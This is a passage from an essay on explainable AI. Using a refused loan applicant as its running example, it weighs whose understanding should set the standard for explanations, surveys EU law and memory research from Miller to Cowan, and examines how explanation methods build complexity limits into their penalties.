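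The refused applicant knows little about statistics, but she may know from her family's history that banks once denied loans to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones, a practice called redlining. She could see a problem with the zip code that the developer missed. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it mentions skewed training data but not the policies, such as redlining, that skewed them. They also categorized how 58 papers on interpretability described their readers. Practical knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers, personal experience of the subject in 12, and formal knowledge of the social setting in only four.

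The objection only partly applies to Zhou and Danks, who define their groups by aims. Anyone who wants to understand a system's inner workings counts as an engineer, whatever their job. But Zhou and Danks also assume that engineers will typically be highly educated in the relevant concepts. A lawyer who audits the bank's model has an engineer's aim but a layperson's training, so they would not understand an explanation written for Zhou and Danks's typical engineer.

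Separating knowledge from needs makes the framework of Suresh and colleagues more accurate but harder to use. Three types of knowledge in three contexts, with seven objectives, give 63 combinations, and most people fit several. A bank won't write a separate explanation for each combination. The framework is more useful for describing the participants in a study, so that others can judge which readers the results apply to. Like the other two, it provides no rule for whose needs should come first when the bank can't meet them all.

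### Five candidates for the standard

The person affected by a decision has an obvious claim. She bears the loss if the model is wrong, and she knows things nobody at the bank knows, for instance that the card debt belongs to someone with the same name. If she can't understand the explanation, the bank may never learn of the mistake.

However, she sees only one case. In Kim's mortgage example, the bank didn't discover that its system discriminated until it submitted ten fake applications. Every refused applicant could understand their own letter perfectly and still not notice a pattern across thousands of letters. A standard based only on what affected people understand would miss harms that show up in aggregate, and it would make the lender worry more about gaming.

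Another option is the typical member of the group that will use the explanation. Researchers can recruit and test such people, and a company can reasonably be expected to know who they are. If the group is loan officers, improving a typical officer's understanding improves thousands of decisions.

The trouble is that an average hides the people below it. Suppose 70% of refused applicants understand the bank's letter and the bank refuses 10,000 people a year. The typical applicant understands, but 3,000 people do not. They are unlikely to be a random 3,000, since people with little schooling or a different first language will probably be overrepresented. (A later section covers measured differences between readers.)

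Experts can find faults in a loan model that no letter to an applicant would reveal. Most people rely on experts to judge whether a bridge or a medicine is safe, and it isn't obvious why loan models should be different. An expert can also work with a more detailed and therefore more faithful explanation.

But experts are already the readers explanation methods serve best. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) report in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* that organisations mainly use these methods internally, to help developers debug models. An expert standard could let a bank call its model interpretable without changing anything for applicants. Such a standard also has to specify the kind of expert. Participants at a workshop held by Bhatt and colleagues pointed out that doctors need to know how a diagnostic model fails before they can comfortably overrule it, but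 may not have time to learn. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a new profession might emerge to translate between medicine and machine learning.

A more demanding standard is that the least able reader who must act on the explanation should be able to understand it. This excludes people who are merely curious and includes, say, a refused applicant with a month to appeal. The best argument for this standard is that explanations can widen existing inequalities. Participants at the same workshop discussed a tool that tells people why it rejected their application to rent an apartment. They thought brokers and well-informed applicants would use the reasons to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would keep being rejected. This was a prediction from a group of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers, but it is plausible. An explanation that the least able applicants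 could use would reduce the gap.

The main objection is that the standard may set no minimum reading ability. Some applicants can't read, and no letter will be simple enough for them. Simplifying letters for people who read poorly also starts to remove information that other readers need. A letter with one reason is easier to follow than a letter with three, but it omits two reasons that an applicant might have contested. The bank could instead provide an adviser to go through the decision with anyone who needs help. This seems sensible, but the standard would then be what a reader can understand with help, and the bank would have to say how much help it assumes.

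Finally, interpretability could mean that the best available analyst can understand the model. This is the right standard for asking whether people can check a model at all. If that analyst can't find out why the model refuses loans after months of work, the bank's auditor won't either. But the analyst's success would establish very little. It wouldn't help the applicant, and the auditor may be unable to hire the analyst. Everyone else would have to take the analyst's word for what the model does, so they would be little better off than before.

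These standards conflict only when one explanation has to serve several purposes. For a letter that people must act on, the standard of the least able reader seems best, provided that the bank also offers help. That standard would be wrong for an audit, because the auditor needs detail that most applicants couldn't use. The bank still has to decide how to divide its effort between the letter and the audit.

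### What law and official guidance choose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, bases its standard on the person whose data a company uses. Article 12 requires companies to give people information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" and in clear and plain language. For fully automated decisions, Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

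Whether information is intelligible depends on who reads it. In its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, took "intelligible" to mean that an "average member of the intended audience" should understand the information. Companies are supposed to know whose data they collect and use that knowledge to judge what those people are likely to understand. A company that deals with working professionals can assume more knowledge than one that deals with children. Companies that are unsure can use methods such as user panels and readability tests.

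The guidelines add some protection for readers below the average. A company that knows vulnerable people use its service, including people with disabilities, should take their difficulties into account. Information for children should use suitable vocabulary and tone. For children too young to read, the Article 29 Working Party allows the company to address the parents as well, so the standard is in effect understanding with help.

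In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied these duties to a case much like the refused loan. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The firm that made the assessment told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

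An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed that the firm should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate.

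The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that people can't fully use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand why a decision went against them. The explanation must therefore be one that the affected person can understand and act on.

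The expert's list and the Court's ruling serve different purposes. The formula and the scores would help someone check whether the firm's explanation was true, while a short, plain explanation is easier for CK to understand. She could easily have understood a letter about her excellent credit standing, but it would have misled her. Someone better equipped therefore still needs to verify an explanation that satisfies the affected person. The Austrian court raised this possibility when it asked whether the firm could disclose protected information only to an authority or court, which would then check it.

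The EU's AI Act requires different information for different readers. As Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) explain in *Transparency as Answerability*, it divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as banks, to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Article 86, in the amended text quoted by *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), gives people subject to certain decisions, such as loan applicants, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Providers must also document the system's general logic, which is more useful to an auditor.

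Most of this is not yet in force. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring. It is less clear when applicants can first rely on Article 86, which is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but covers only decisions based on such systems.

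In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published four voluntary principles of explainable AI. One of them, "meaningful", is that a system should provide explanations its intended consumers can understand. Like the EU guidelines, this principle makes the standard depend on the audience. Neither NIST nor the EU texts specify what proportion of the audience must understand an explanation, or how well, so a bank and a regulator could test the same letter on the same people and still disagree about whether it passed.

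### One record or several explanations

Separate explanations for readers with different needs could mislead when taken together, even if each is clear and accurate. For example, the bank could send the applicant a letter, show the officer a summary and give the auditor a technical report.

Suppose the applicant's zip code lowered her score by 35 points. Without that deduction, she would have scored 615 and received the loan. The bank's letter correctly states that paying off $4,000 of debt would also have been enough. The auditor correctly reports that the zip code made the difference. The applicant never sees that report, so she pays off the debt and doesn't complain, unaware that she had reason to question the use of her zip code.

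*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 proposal for what it calls hospitable interpretability, addresses this kind of problem. It starts with a developer and a regulator who study the same chart of how much each input contributed to a decision and disagree about whether it explains anything. Under the proposal, the bank would keep one record of the decision, with a separate marked answer to each legitimate question, rather than improve the chart or make a different one for each reader. The record would openly show where the answers diverge. The applicant would see the answer about her debt beside the answer about her zip code.

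People can answer a question from a shared record only if it holds the relevant information. *Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. In a related formal definition, Brännström and colleagues call a system transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that its structure provides answers to that person's legitimate questions. They apply the definition to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. If the bank buys its scores from another company and receives only the number 580, no explanation method at the bank can truthfully tell the applicant how much her zip code lowered her score.

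Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the reader can understand the answer. They argue that questions arising from a person's own rights and duties will tend to have answers that the person finds comparatively easy to follow, but they don't claim that this always holds, and it clearly didn't in CK's case. Her question was legitimate, and the formula would have answered much of it, but the Court held that a formula alone was not enough.

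Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a compromise in which each audience gets a different view of a shared body of evidence. Each view lists its simplifications and links to the supporting material. If the bank corrects an error in the evidence, it must review every view that depends on that evidence. This reduces the risk that the letter and the audit report will become inconsistent by accident. The proposal has not been tested with readers, and Zhu and colleagues list several drawbacks, including the work of maintaining the views and privacy rules that may prevent readers from inspecting the evidence.

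Zhu and colleagues also warn that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation, which is a serious risk in an audit. An auditor who reads only the bank's record depends on the bank's choice of what to record. They suggest that adversarial scrutiny may need independent accounts. *Explanation Multiplicity* gives another reason for independent accounts. It argues that an audit is worth commissioning only because two auditors would reach the same conclusion, and that current methods for tracing a neural network's behaviour to its internal components don't meet this standard. If the bank's model were a neural network, a record based on one analysis might look authoritative even though a second analyst would have produced a different one. The auditor should therefore be able to run the model on new cases as well as read the record.

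The applicant could receive either one explanation tailored to her or a record that also shows the answers given to others. The full record protects her better if the bank would rather not mention zip codes. But it is longer, and the law also requires the explanation to be concise. Four marked answers and a note on where they differ might alert her to the discrimination, but she might also stop reading before she gets to it.

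## What limits do human memory and attention set?

Even if the applicant reads all four marked answers, she can compare them only if she still remembers the first while reading the fourth. The best-known estimate of how much a person can hold in mind, seven items plus or minus two, goes back to the psychologist George Miller. His paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments on two abilities that both gave results near seven, and he argued that the match was a coincidence.

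### What Miller measured

One of these abilities is absolute judgment, which means identifying a single stimulus with nothing to compare it to. In one experiment, listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it by its assigned number. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three different ones, and rarely did with four, but they made many mistakes with fourteen.

Miller measured the listeners' performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds another bit. Identifying one of fourteen equally likely tones takes 3.8 bits, but the listeners' answers never conveyed more than about 2.5. That is equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly, since 2^2.5 is about 5.7. The limit was 1.9 bits for saltiness (about four levels), 2.3 for brightness (about five) and 3.25 for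 the position of a pointer on a line (about ten).

This limit affects explanations that use colour or size. If a chart showed each feature's importance in one of twenty shades of grey, readers would probably confuse many of the shades. Printing the numbers would avoid the problem.

The other ability is immediate memory, which is tested by having a person hear a list and repeat it. Most people can repeat about seven digits, or about five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits of information, so seven digits carry about 23. Each word carries about 10 bits, so five words carry about 50. Miller first guessed that immediate memory, like absolute judgment, was limited to a fixed amount of information, but people would then have remembered only two or three of the words.

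| Material | Bits per item | Items recalled | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits (0 or 1) | 1 | About 9 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | About 7 | 23 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | About 5 | 50 |

From the top row to the bottom, the total information grows more than fivefold, while the number of items falls by less than half. Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgment, but the number of items limits immediate memory. He called these items chunks. A person treats a chunk as one item because its parts are already familiar together.

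### Why the number of chunks depends on the reader

A reader who sees no pattern in the letters CIAFBINSA has nine chunks to remember, which is more than most people can manage. A reader who knows the names of American government agencies can split the letters into CIA, FBI and NSA and remember three chunks. The number of chunks depends on what the reader knows, so nobody can count them from the string alone.

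How letters are grouped also affects how easily people recall them. *New Information Is Easier To Learn When Composed of Familiar Elements* (Rea, 2015) gives the example that people recall FBI, CIA, JFK, IRS and USA more easily than BIC, IAJ, FKI, RSU and SAF. The two lists contain the same letters in the same order, except that the first F has moved to the end.

People can learn new chunks, but it takes practice. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught 20 people to rename groups of binary digits. In one version, they split the digits into threes and gave each group a number from 0 to 7, so that 101000100 became 5, 0, 4. After five or ten minutes of study, they could remember more binary digits than before, but fewer than Smith expected. They seemed to lose part of the next group while translating the previous one. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about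 40 binary digits without error. A reader who has just studied the key to an unfamiliar diagram is probably in a similar position to Smith's volunteers.

### Cowan's four chunks

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the underlying limit on memory averages about four chunks, with a range of three to five. The usual figure of seven digits may overstate this limit because people silently rehearse digits and group them.

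To measure a limit in chunks, researchers have to know what the chunks are. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that made it hard for people to group or rehearse items. Some showed too many items too briefly for people to group them. Others had people repeat a single word over and over, which blocks silent rehearsal. He also looked for sudden drops in speed or accuracy beyond about four items, and for indirect signs of a limit, such as people's tendency to recall long lists in clusters of about four.

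Cowan excluded experiments in which the items stayed visible during recall, because people could report a few, look again and memorize more. He also excluded tasks in which people had to store intermediate results while working something out.

These exclusions make the limit of four items a better measure of memory, but less useful for judging how much of an explanation a person can follow. A loan officer using a decision tree can handle more items by looking back at the tree and drawing on what they know about lending, but fewer if they also have to remember intermediate results. Cowan calls limits measured under such mixed conditions "compound" and expects them to matter in real tasks such as problem solving.

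*The value of a simple theory of working memory* (Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott, 2024) draws a practical lesson from Cowan's work. In Cowan's theory, the same overall limit applies to words and pictures together, so people can't take in twice as much just because half of it is in pictures. A bank that adds a chart to a long letter may make the letter clearer, but the applicant still has to hold the chart and the text within the same limit.

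### What current research disputes

Psychologists still disagree about how working memory is limited. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two schools. One holds that working memory has a fixed number of slots, about four, and that people guess about anything that doesn't fit. The other holds that people can store any number of items, but that the items share a limited resource, so each additional item makes memory of the others less precise.

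The measured number also depends on the task. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, gave the same 50 adults two tests. In one, participants saw between six and twelve coloured squares for about an eighth of a second, and a second later had to say whether a marked square had changed colour. Someone who remembers k of the N squares will answer correctly if the marked square is among them and will otherwise guess, which gives the formula

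k = N × (share of changes noticed + share of unchanged squares recognised − 1)

For example, a person who is right 75% of the time in both cases with eight squares has a k of 8 × 0.5, or 4. The average k was 4.2. In the other test, participants learned to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as red or square, and then responded to figures that combined several of them. Average capacity on this test was 6.5. Morra and colleagues suggest that both tests draw on the same resource, but that carrying out the procedure of the squares test uses up some of it.

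Even the scoring method affected the result. When Morra and colleagues reanalysed the squares test with a statistical model that allowed for lapses of attention, they got 5.6 or 4.5, depending on how they treated the lapses.

Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019) concluded in *How does chunking help working memory* that the number of chunks working memory can hold depends on their size. They found that a familiar chunk early in a list helped people remember the unrelated items that followed, so chunking does free some capacity. But when chunks shared elements, as CIA and FBI share the letter I, larger chunks freed less capacity than small ones.

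*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) tested grouping with pictures. Participants always began with a set of three items, such as three colours, and usually had to remember further sets too. They recalled 2.60 of the first three items when there were no others, 2.24 with one extra set of three, 2.08 with three extra sets of one, and 1.54 with three extra sets of three. So both the number of items and the number of groups affected recall. If the bank sorts twelve reasons under four headings, the applicant may find them easier to remember than an unsorted list, but probably harder than four single reasons.

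### Expertise and other differences between people

Chess provides the classic evidence that experts form larger chunks. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to view each position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master apparently did better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, not because he had a better memory in general.

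The study had only three players, and later research has qualified the result for random boards. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. Expertise still correlated with memory for scrambled material at 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. They attribute this to experts knowing more patterns, a few of which turn up by chance even in random material. This supports the idea of chunks, but experts' advantage shrinks on random material rather than vanishing.

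Expertise can also be narrow. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that Bilalić and colleagues found chess players did much better on positions from openings they specialised in. Outside those openings, a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master.

A loan officer may likewise read "two years of credit history, one card, no previous loans" as a single familiar item, a thin credit file, while an applicant has to remember three separate facts. But if the bank's model combines attributes in ways that no lender would, the officer is more like the chess master facing a random board. Lending experience then helps less, and knowledge of the model itself may matter more.

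Memory capacity also varies among people with similar knowledge. On the squares test of Morra and colleagues, the standard deviation was 1.3 items. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in six would score below three. Some of that spread is measurement error, but the bank's applicants probably vary more than the participants, who were mostly psychology students.

Digit span even varies by language. *The 7±2 Urban Legend* (Jones, 2002) reports averages of 9.9 digits in Chinese and 5.8 in Welsh, because people can hold about two seconds of speech and the Chinese words for digits are shorter. Jones objected to programmers using seven, plus or minus two, to decide how complex code should be. His objection applies equally to explanations, and the next section covers methods with such numbers built in.

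### Remembering an explanation and consulting it

Most of these experiments took the material away before testing people, but readers of an explanation can often keep it in front of them. *Cognitive Load Theory* (2020), Leading Learner's summary for teachers, says that learners must actively hold transient information, such as speech, in working memory but can revisit written text and diagrams.

Chase and Simon's players also did a version of the chess task in which the original board stayed in view. They could look back at it at any time, so they had to remember only what they had seen in their last glance. Jones suggests a similar exercise, multiplying 23 by 15 from memory and then multiplying two other numbers while looking at them. Most people will find the second calculation easier, though they still have to keep track of the carries.

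A written decision tree can therefore have far more than four or seven nodes and still be usable. The officer reads one question, answers it and moves to the next, and can forget the earlier questions because they are still on the page. Working memory becomes a problem when the officer has to combine parts that are far apart. To check whether rule 12 conflicts with rule 1,900, for instance, the officer must remember one while looking for the other.

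Memory matters more when a person can no longer consult the explanation. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, information in short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless a person rehearses it. An applicant who hears over the phone why she was refused has to write the reasons down, keep repeating them or connect them to something she already knows. If she has the reasons in a letter, she can reread them a month later when she writes her appeal.

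A test of understanding should therefore match how people will use the explanation. Hase and Bansal's students, who had trouble remembering 16 examples, might have done better if they could see the examples during the test. Such a test would suit an officer who will always have the explanation on screen, but not a doctor who must remember at a bedside when a diagnostic model tends to fail.

### Cognitive load theory

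The educational psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues developed cognitive load theory to improve teaching. It connects these findings about memory to how hard something is to understand. In this theory, working memory can handle only a few new items, while long-term memory can store a vast number of familiar patterns, called schemas. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* puts the number of schemas an expert chess player has stored at roughly 10,000. A learner can bring a whole schema into working memory as a single element.

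Element interactivity is the number of elements a learner must consider together because they affect one another. It is low for a list of foreign words, where a student can learn each word without the others, and high for an equation, where changing one term affects what the others must be.

Element interactivity is different from length. Suppose the bank's model adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each of thirty attributes. A reader can understand the effect of card debt without thinking about the others. Now suppose a different model deducts points for card debt only if the applicant rents and earns less than $40,000. The reader must consider all three attributes to understand the effect of any one. An applicant who wants to know how their debt affected their score could find this model harder to follow than the one with thirty attributes.

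In the theory, intrinsic load comes from the material itself. Poor presentation adds extraneous load, for instance when the letter uses codes and explains them on another page. The two loads add up, so poor presentation does the most harm when the material is already difficult. If the refusal is simple, the applicant may have enough capacity left to cope with the codes.

Intrinsic load also depends on the reader. An officer who applies the three-part debt rule every day may treat it as one element. Researchers can count the interacting parts of a text, but they have to estimate what a reader already knows, usually through a test or a teacher's judgment, so they can't calculate an explanation's load from its text alone. They also need to assess that knowledge before they measure understanding. Otherwise they could explain any result by claiming that the readers who did well must have had larger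 chunks.

Guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts, a finding known as the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that novices often learn better from worked examples with detailed steps, because they don't have to search for a solution while trying to understand the problem. Experts already have a procedure, and checking it against the supplied steps takes up working memory. Oksa and colleagues found such an effect in 2010 when readers had to compare one piece of text with another.

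A bank that defines every lending term in its reports may therefore help applicants but slow down its auditor. Letting readers open the definitions when they need them could reduce the problem.

### Attention and time

People can also miss information that they have enough memory to hold. Morey and colleagues describe experiments in which a stranger stops a passer-by to talk, other people carry a door between the two, and a different person takes the stranger's place behind it. About half of the passers-by don't notice the change. They are concentrating on what to say next, which has little to do with the stranger's appearance.

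The experiment shows that people can miss something obvious when their goal directs their attention elsewhere. Its miss rate of one half doesn't necessarily apply to sentences in a letter, which people can reread. But an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan may concentrate on the advice about her card debt and pass over the deduction for her zip code, and a longer letter gives her more chances to miss such details.

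Time is a separate limit. Morra and colleagues also ran their squares test with the squares visible for five seconds instead of an eighth of a second. The average estimate of capacity rose from 4.2 squares to 7.5, with the higher figure coming from displays of ten or twelve. Several participants said they had used the extra time to group colours into national flags or football shirts. The extra time probably let them form chunks without increasing their basic capacity.

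These results come from tests with squares, so they don't measure how long an explanation takes to read. As a first estimate, an officer who reads 200 words a minute and has ten minutes for a file can read at most 2,000 words, however good their memory is, and fewer if they also have to think about what they read or check the applicant's documents.

The limits bear on different features of an explanation:

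| Human limit | Feature of the explanation | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory capacity | Number of unfamiliar items the reader must hold at once | An applicant hears six unrelated reasons over the phone |
| Capacity to relate elements to one another | Interactions between items | The effect of debt depends on income and home ownership |
| Selective attention | Length, and how much of it has nothing to do with the reader's goal | The zip code deduction appears on the third page of a letter |
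| Available time | Time needed to read and think | An officer has ten minutes for a file with a 3,000-word report |
| Short-term retention | Recall after the explanation is gone | An applicant argues her case at a meeting without the letter |

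## Where do explanation methods build in these limits?

Explanation methods usually represent human limits as a restriction on size. Many of them choose an explanation by solving a problem of the form

minimise L(f, g) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and g is a candidate explanation, such as a short list of rules. L is the explanation's error, such as the percentage of applications on which the rules and the bank's model disagree. Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity, for example one that grows with each added rule. Without Ω, the best explanation of the bank's model would be the model itself, because its error is zero.

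L compares two functions, so a developer can calculate it without thinking about readers. Any assumption about what a person can take in has to go into Ω, where it looks like a technical setting. Suppose the bank has three candidate explanations, and each rule adds either 1 or 0.25 to the total:

| Explanation | Error (%) | Total at 1 per rule | Total at 0.25 per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rules | 20 | 22 | 20.5 |
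| 5 rules | 10 | 15 | 11.25 |
| 20 rules | 4 | 24 | 9 |

The bank should show five rules under the higher penalty for each added rule and twenty under the lower one, even though the model and data are the same. The penalty represents how much accuracy a reader should give up to avoid reading one more rule, and whoever sets it makes that judgement for the reader.

### Common forms of the penalty

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is a well-known method for explaining a model's outputs one at a time. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) describes how it works. To explain why a bank's model refused an application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of features, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

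LIME usually looks for a good explanation with no more than K features. Its penalty, Ω, is zero for an explanation within that limit and infinite for a longer one. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, note that machine learning researchers typically leave the choice of K to application developers, who find it abstract and difficult.

Other methods count different things:

| Method | What the penalty or cap counts | What the reader has to do |
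|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features in the weighted sum | Compare up to K contributions |
| Sparse scoring system | Features, with small whole numbers as weights | Add up a few numbers |
| Decision tree | Depth, or number of leaves | Follow one path, or survey them all |
| Rule list | Conditions per rule, or number of rules | Check each condition |
| Counterfactual explanation | Features that change | Compare two versions of one case |

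Scoring systems limit the difficulty of the arithmetic as well as the number of features. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) describe limiting the number of attributes as the most common way to reduce a reader's mental effort, and they list whole-number weights as another. A reader can add 3, 2 and −1 without a calculator, but probably not 2.847, 1.936 and −0.871.

The choice of what to count matters most for decision trees. A tree of depth four can have 16 leaves, and so 16 rules, and each extra level can double that number. Capping the depth therefore helps the officer, who follows one path, more than the auditor, who needs to understand the whole tree.

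Methods for generating counterfactual explanations, such as the bank's advice about card debt, often favour changes to only one or two features. One possible reason, which Honegger takes from a review by Tim Miller (not the George Miller of the number seven), is that people tend to select one or two causes of an event as "the" explanation. But people may be able to understand more causes than they choose to mention. A short plan can also be harder to carry out. Suppose the refused applicant could reach 600 points either by paying off $4,000 of card debt or by paying off $1,500, closing an unused card and correcting an old address. She might prefer the second plan, but a cap of two changes would exclude it.

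### What a cap leaves out

Suppose ten attributes contribute to a refusal, and their contributions have absolute sizes of 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 20. A designer who adopts Miller's limit of seven will show the seven largest, which total 18, or 90%. A designer who adopts Cowan's limit of four will show the four largest, which total 14, or 70%. Switching from Miller's limit to Cowan's therefore triples the share left out, from 10% to 30%.

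With four attributes on the list, the missing ones total 6, more than the largest one shown. The fourth and fifth are tied at 2. If one is the length of the applicant's credit history and the other is her zip code, whether she learns that her zip code counted depends on an arbitrary tie-break.

How much a cap leaves out also depends on the model. If all ten attributes contributed 2, showing seven would cover 70% of the total and showing four would cover 40%. The designer could instead require the list to cover at least 80% of the total, however many attributes that takes. It would then include five attributes in the first case and eight in the second. This keeps the omission small, but the list may be too long to use.

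### Constants credited to human cognition

Some authors defend a particular limit by citing what people can remember or understand. *Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")* (2021) argues that people best understand models made of many small rules, because short-term memory may hold as few as four to seven items.

The paper bases its argument on a theory of expertise in which long-term memory stores many small rules, each of which responds to a pattern in short-term memory. The theory is a reason to keep each rule short, but it doesn't limit how many rules an expert can know. It also gives little guidance about an applicant, who hasn't learned any of the bank's rules.

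*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees with maximum depths of 4 and 20. It objects that explanations from the deeper trees are far longer than a "5-9 threshold" for human understanding. The paper credits this threshold to a 2000 work by Feldman, though the range is the same as Miller's seven plus or minus two. The deeper trees were also less accurate in this comparison, which is a good reason to prefer the shallow trees on these data regardless of the limits of human memory.

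A method can favour simple rules to help readers or to improve prediction, and the two reasons are easy to confuse. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) point out that most rule-learning algorithms favour simple rules, which help to avoid overfitting (learning accidental patterns in the training data). This benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that it doesn't show shorter rules are easier to interpret, and they found no general preference for shorter rules among the people they tested.

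The reason given for a limit sometimes supports several different numbers. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* sets the depth of an example tree to 3 and says that this "enhances interpretability" by keeping the tree compact and highlighting the most influential features. A tree of depth 2 would be more compact, and one of depth 4 would show more of the influential features.

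Honegger, whose work is a master's thesis, suggests limits for "a person of normal cognition". Such a person could simulate a linear regression with at most two input variables, or a decision tree with a maximum depth of two and four leaves. Honegger cites no test of these limits. They do match two examples later in the thesis, a four-leaf mortgage tree and a formula that predicts an exam score from a student's preparation time and mood:

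score = 10 + 1.5 × hours of preparation + 5 × mood

A student who prepares for 40 hours and has a mood of 4 should score 90. Anyone who can work this out could probably handle a third variable, especially on paper. Participants in Friedler and colleagues' study worked through deeper trees by hand. Honegger also says that how simple a model needs to be depends on its user, which is hard to reconcile with a single limit for everyone of "normal cognition".

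A more elaborate limit appears in SAGE, a system that recommends pivot tables, which are spreadsheet summaries such as average salary by gender and department. Cho (2025), in *Data-Semantics-Aware Recommendation of Diverse Pivot Tables*, describes the system, which Cho developed with Anna Fariha. In one of their examples, an analyst would need ten hours to inspect 300 possible tables. SAGE therefore scores each table, and part of the score is for conciseness. For a table with c cells, the conciseness score is

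1 − 0.03c, if c is at most 16

0.52 × e^(−0.5(c − 16)), if c is more than 16

Suppose the bank's auditor wants to compare refusal rates for three age groups in five regions. The table has 15 cells and a conciseness score of 0.55. Adding a sixth region brings the table to 18 cells and lowers the score to 0.19. At 24 cells, the score is about 0.01. Conciseness makes up a third of SAGE's interpretability score, which makes up half of a table's overall score by default. A useful table with 18 cells can therefore still get the highest overall score, despite its low conciseness score.

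Cho justifies the shape of this curve by cognitive load theory, according to which performance declines sharply when a task demands more than working memory can hold. Cho cites Miller's 1956 paper and a 2007 study by Barrouillet and colleagues of time and cognitive load in working memory. These may support a sharp decline, but Cho doesn't explain why it should begin at 16 cells. Sixteen is more than twice Miller's seven and four times Cowan's four. An auditor can also keep the table in view and use the row and column headings to compare a few cells at a time. A threshold of 16 cells may work well in practice, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

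*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tries to connect the limit more closely to the work a reader has to do by proposing a "cognitive window" for rules that a computer has learned. Rules inside the window are simple enough for people to learn with a limited search and apply without overflowing working memory. The paper scores each logical part by the mental effort it requires instead of counting rules, so two rules of the same length can differ in difficulty. The window is still a hypothesis about readers, and the scores need testing on people.

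### Sparsity in mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability uses similar penalties, although its usual readers are researchers. For instance, training a typical sparse autoencoder minimises a sum of the same form as L + Ω, where L is the error in reconstructing the network's activity and Ω is a penalty for having many active features.

Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which represent data as combinations of a few elements from a larger set. The sparsity penalty didn't originate in research on human memory. The superposition hypothesis also gives researchers a theoretical reason to favour sparsity. It holds that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one in which the computations are sparse and separate. If so, sparse features may be more faithful as well as easier to read. Otherwise, the penalty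 may make the features easier to read but less faithful.

Sparsity limits how many features are active on one input, but not how many exist. Typical sparse autoencoders have millions of possible features, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). A researcher who spent twenty seconds on each description would need about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, to read a million of them, so a person can read only a small selection of the features.

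Researchers draw attribution graphs to show how features work together. Each node is a feature, and each connection shows how much one feature contributed to another on a particular input. These graphs are usually too large to read, so researchers prune the less influential nodes.

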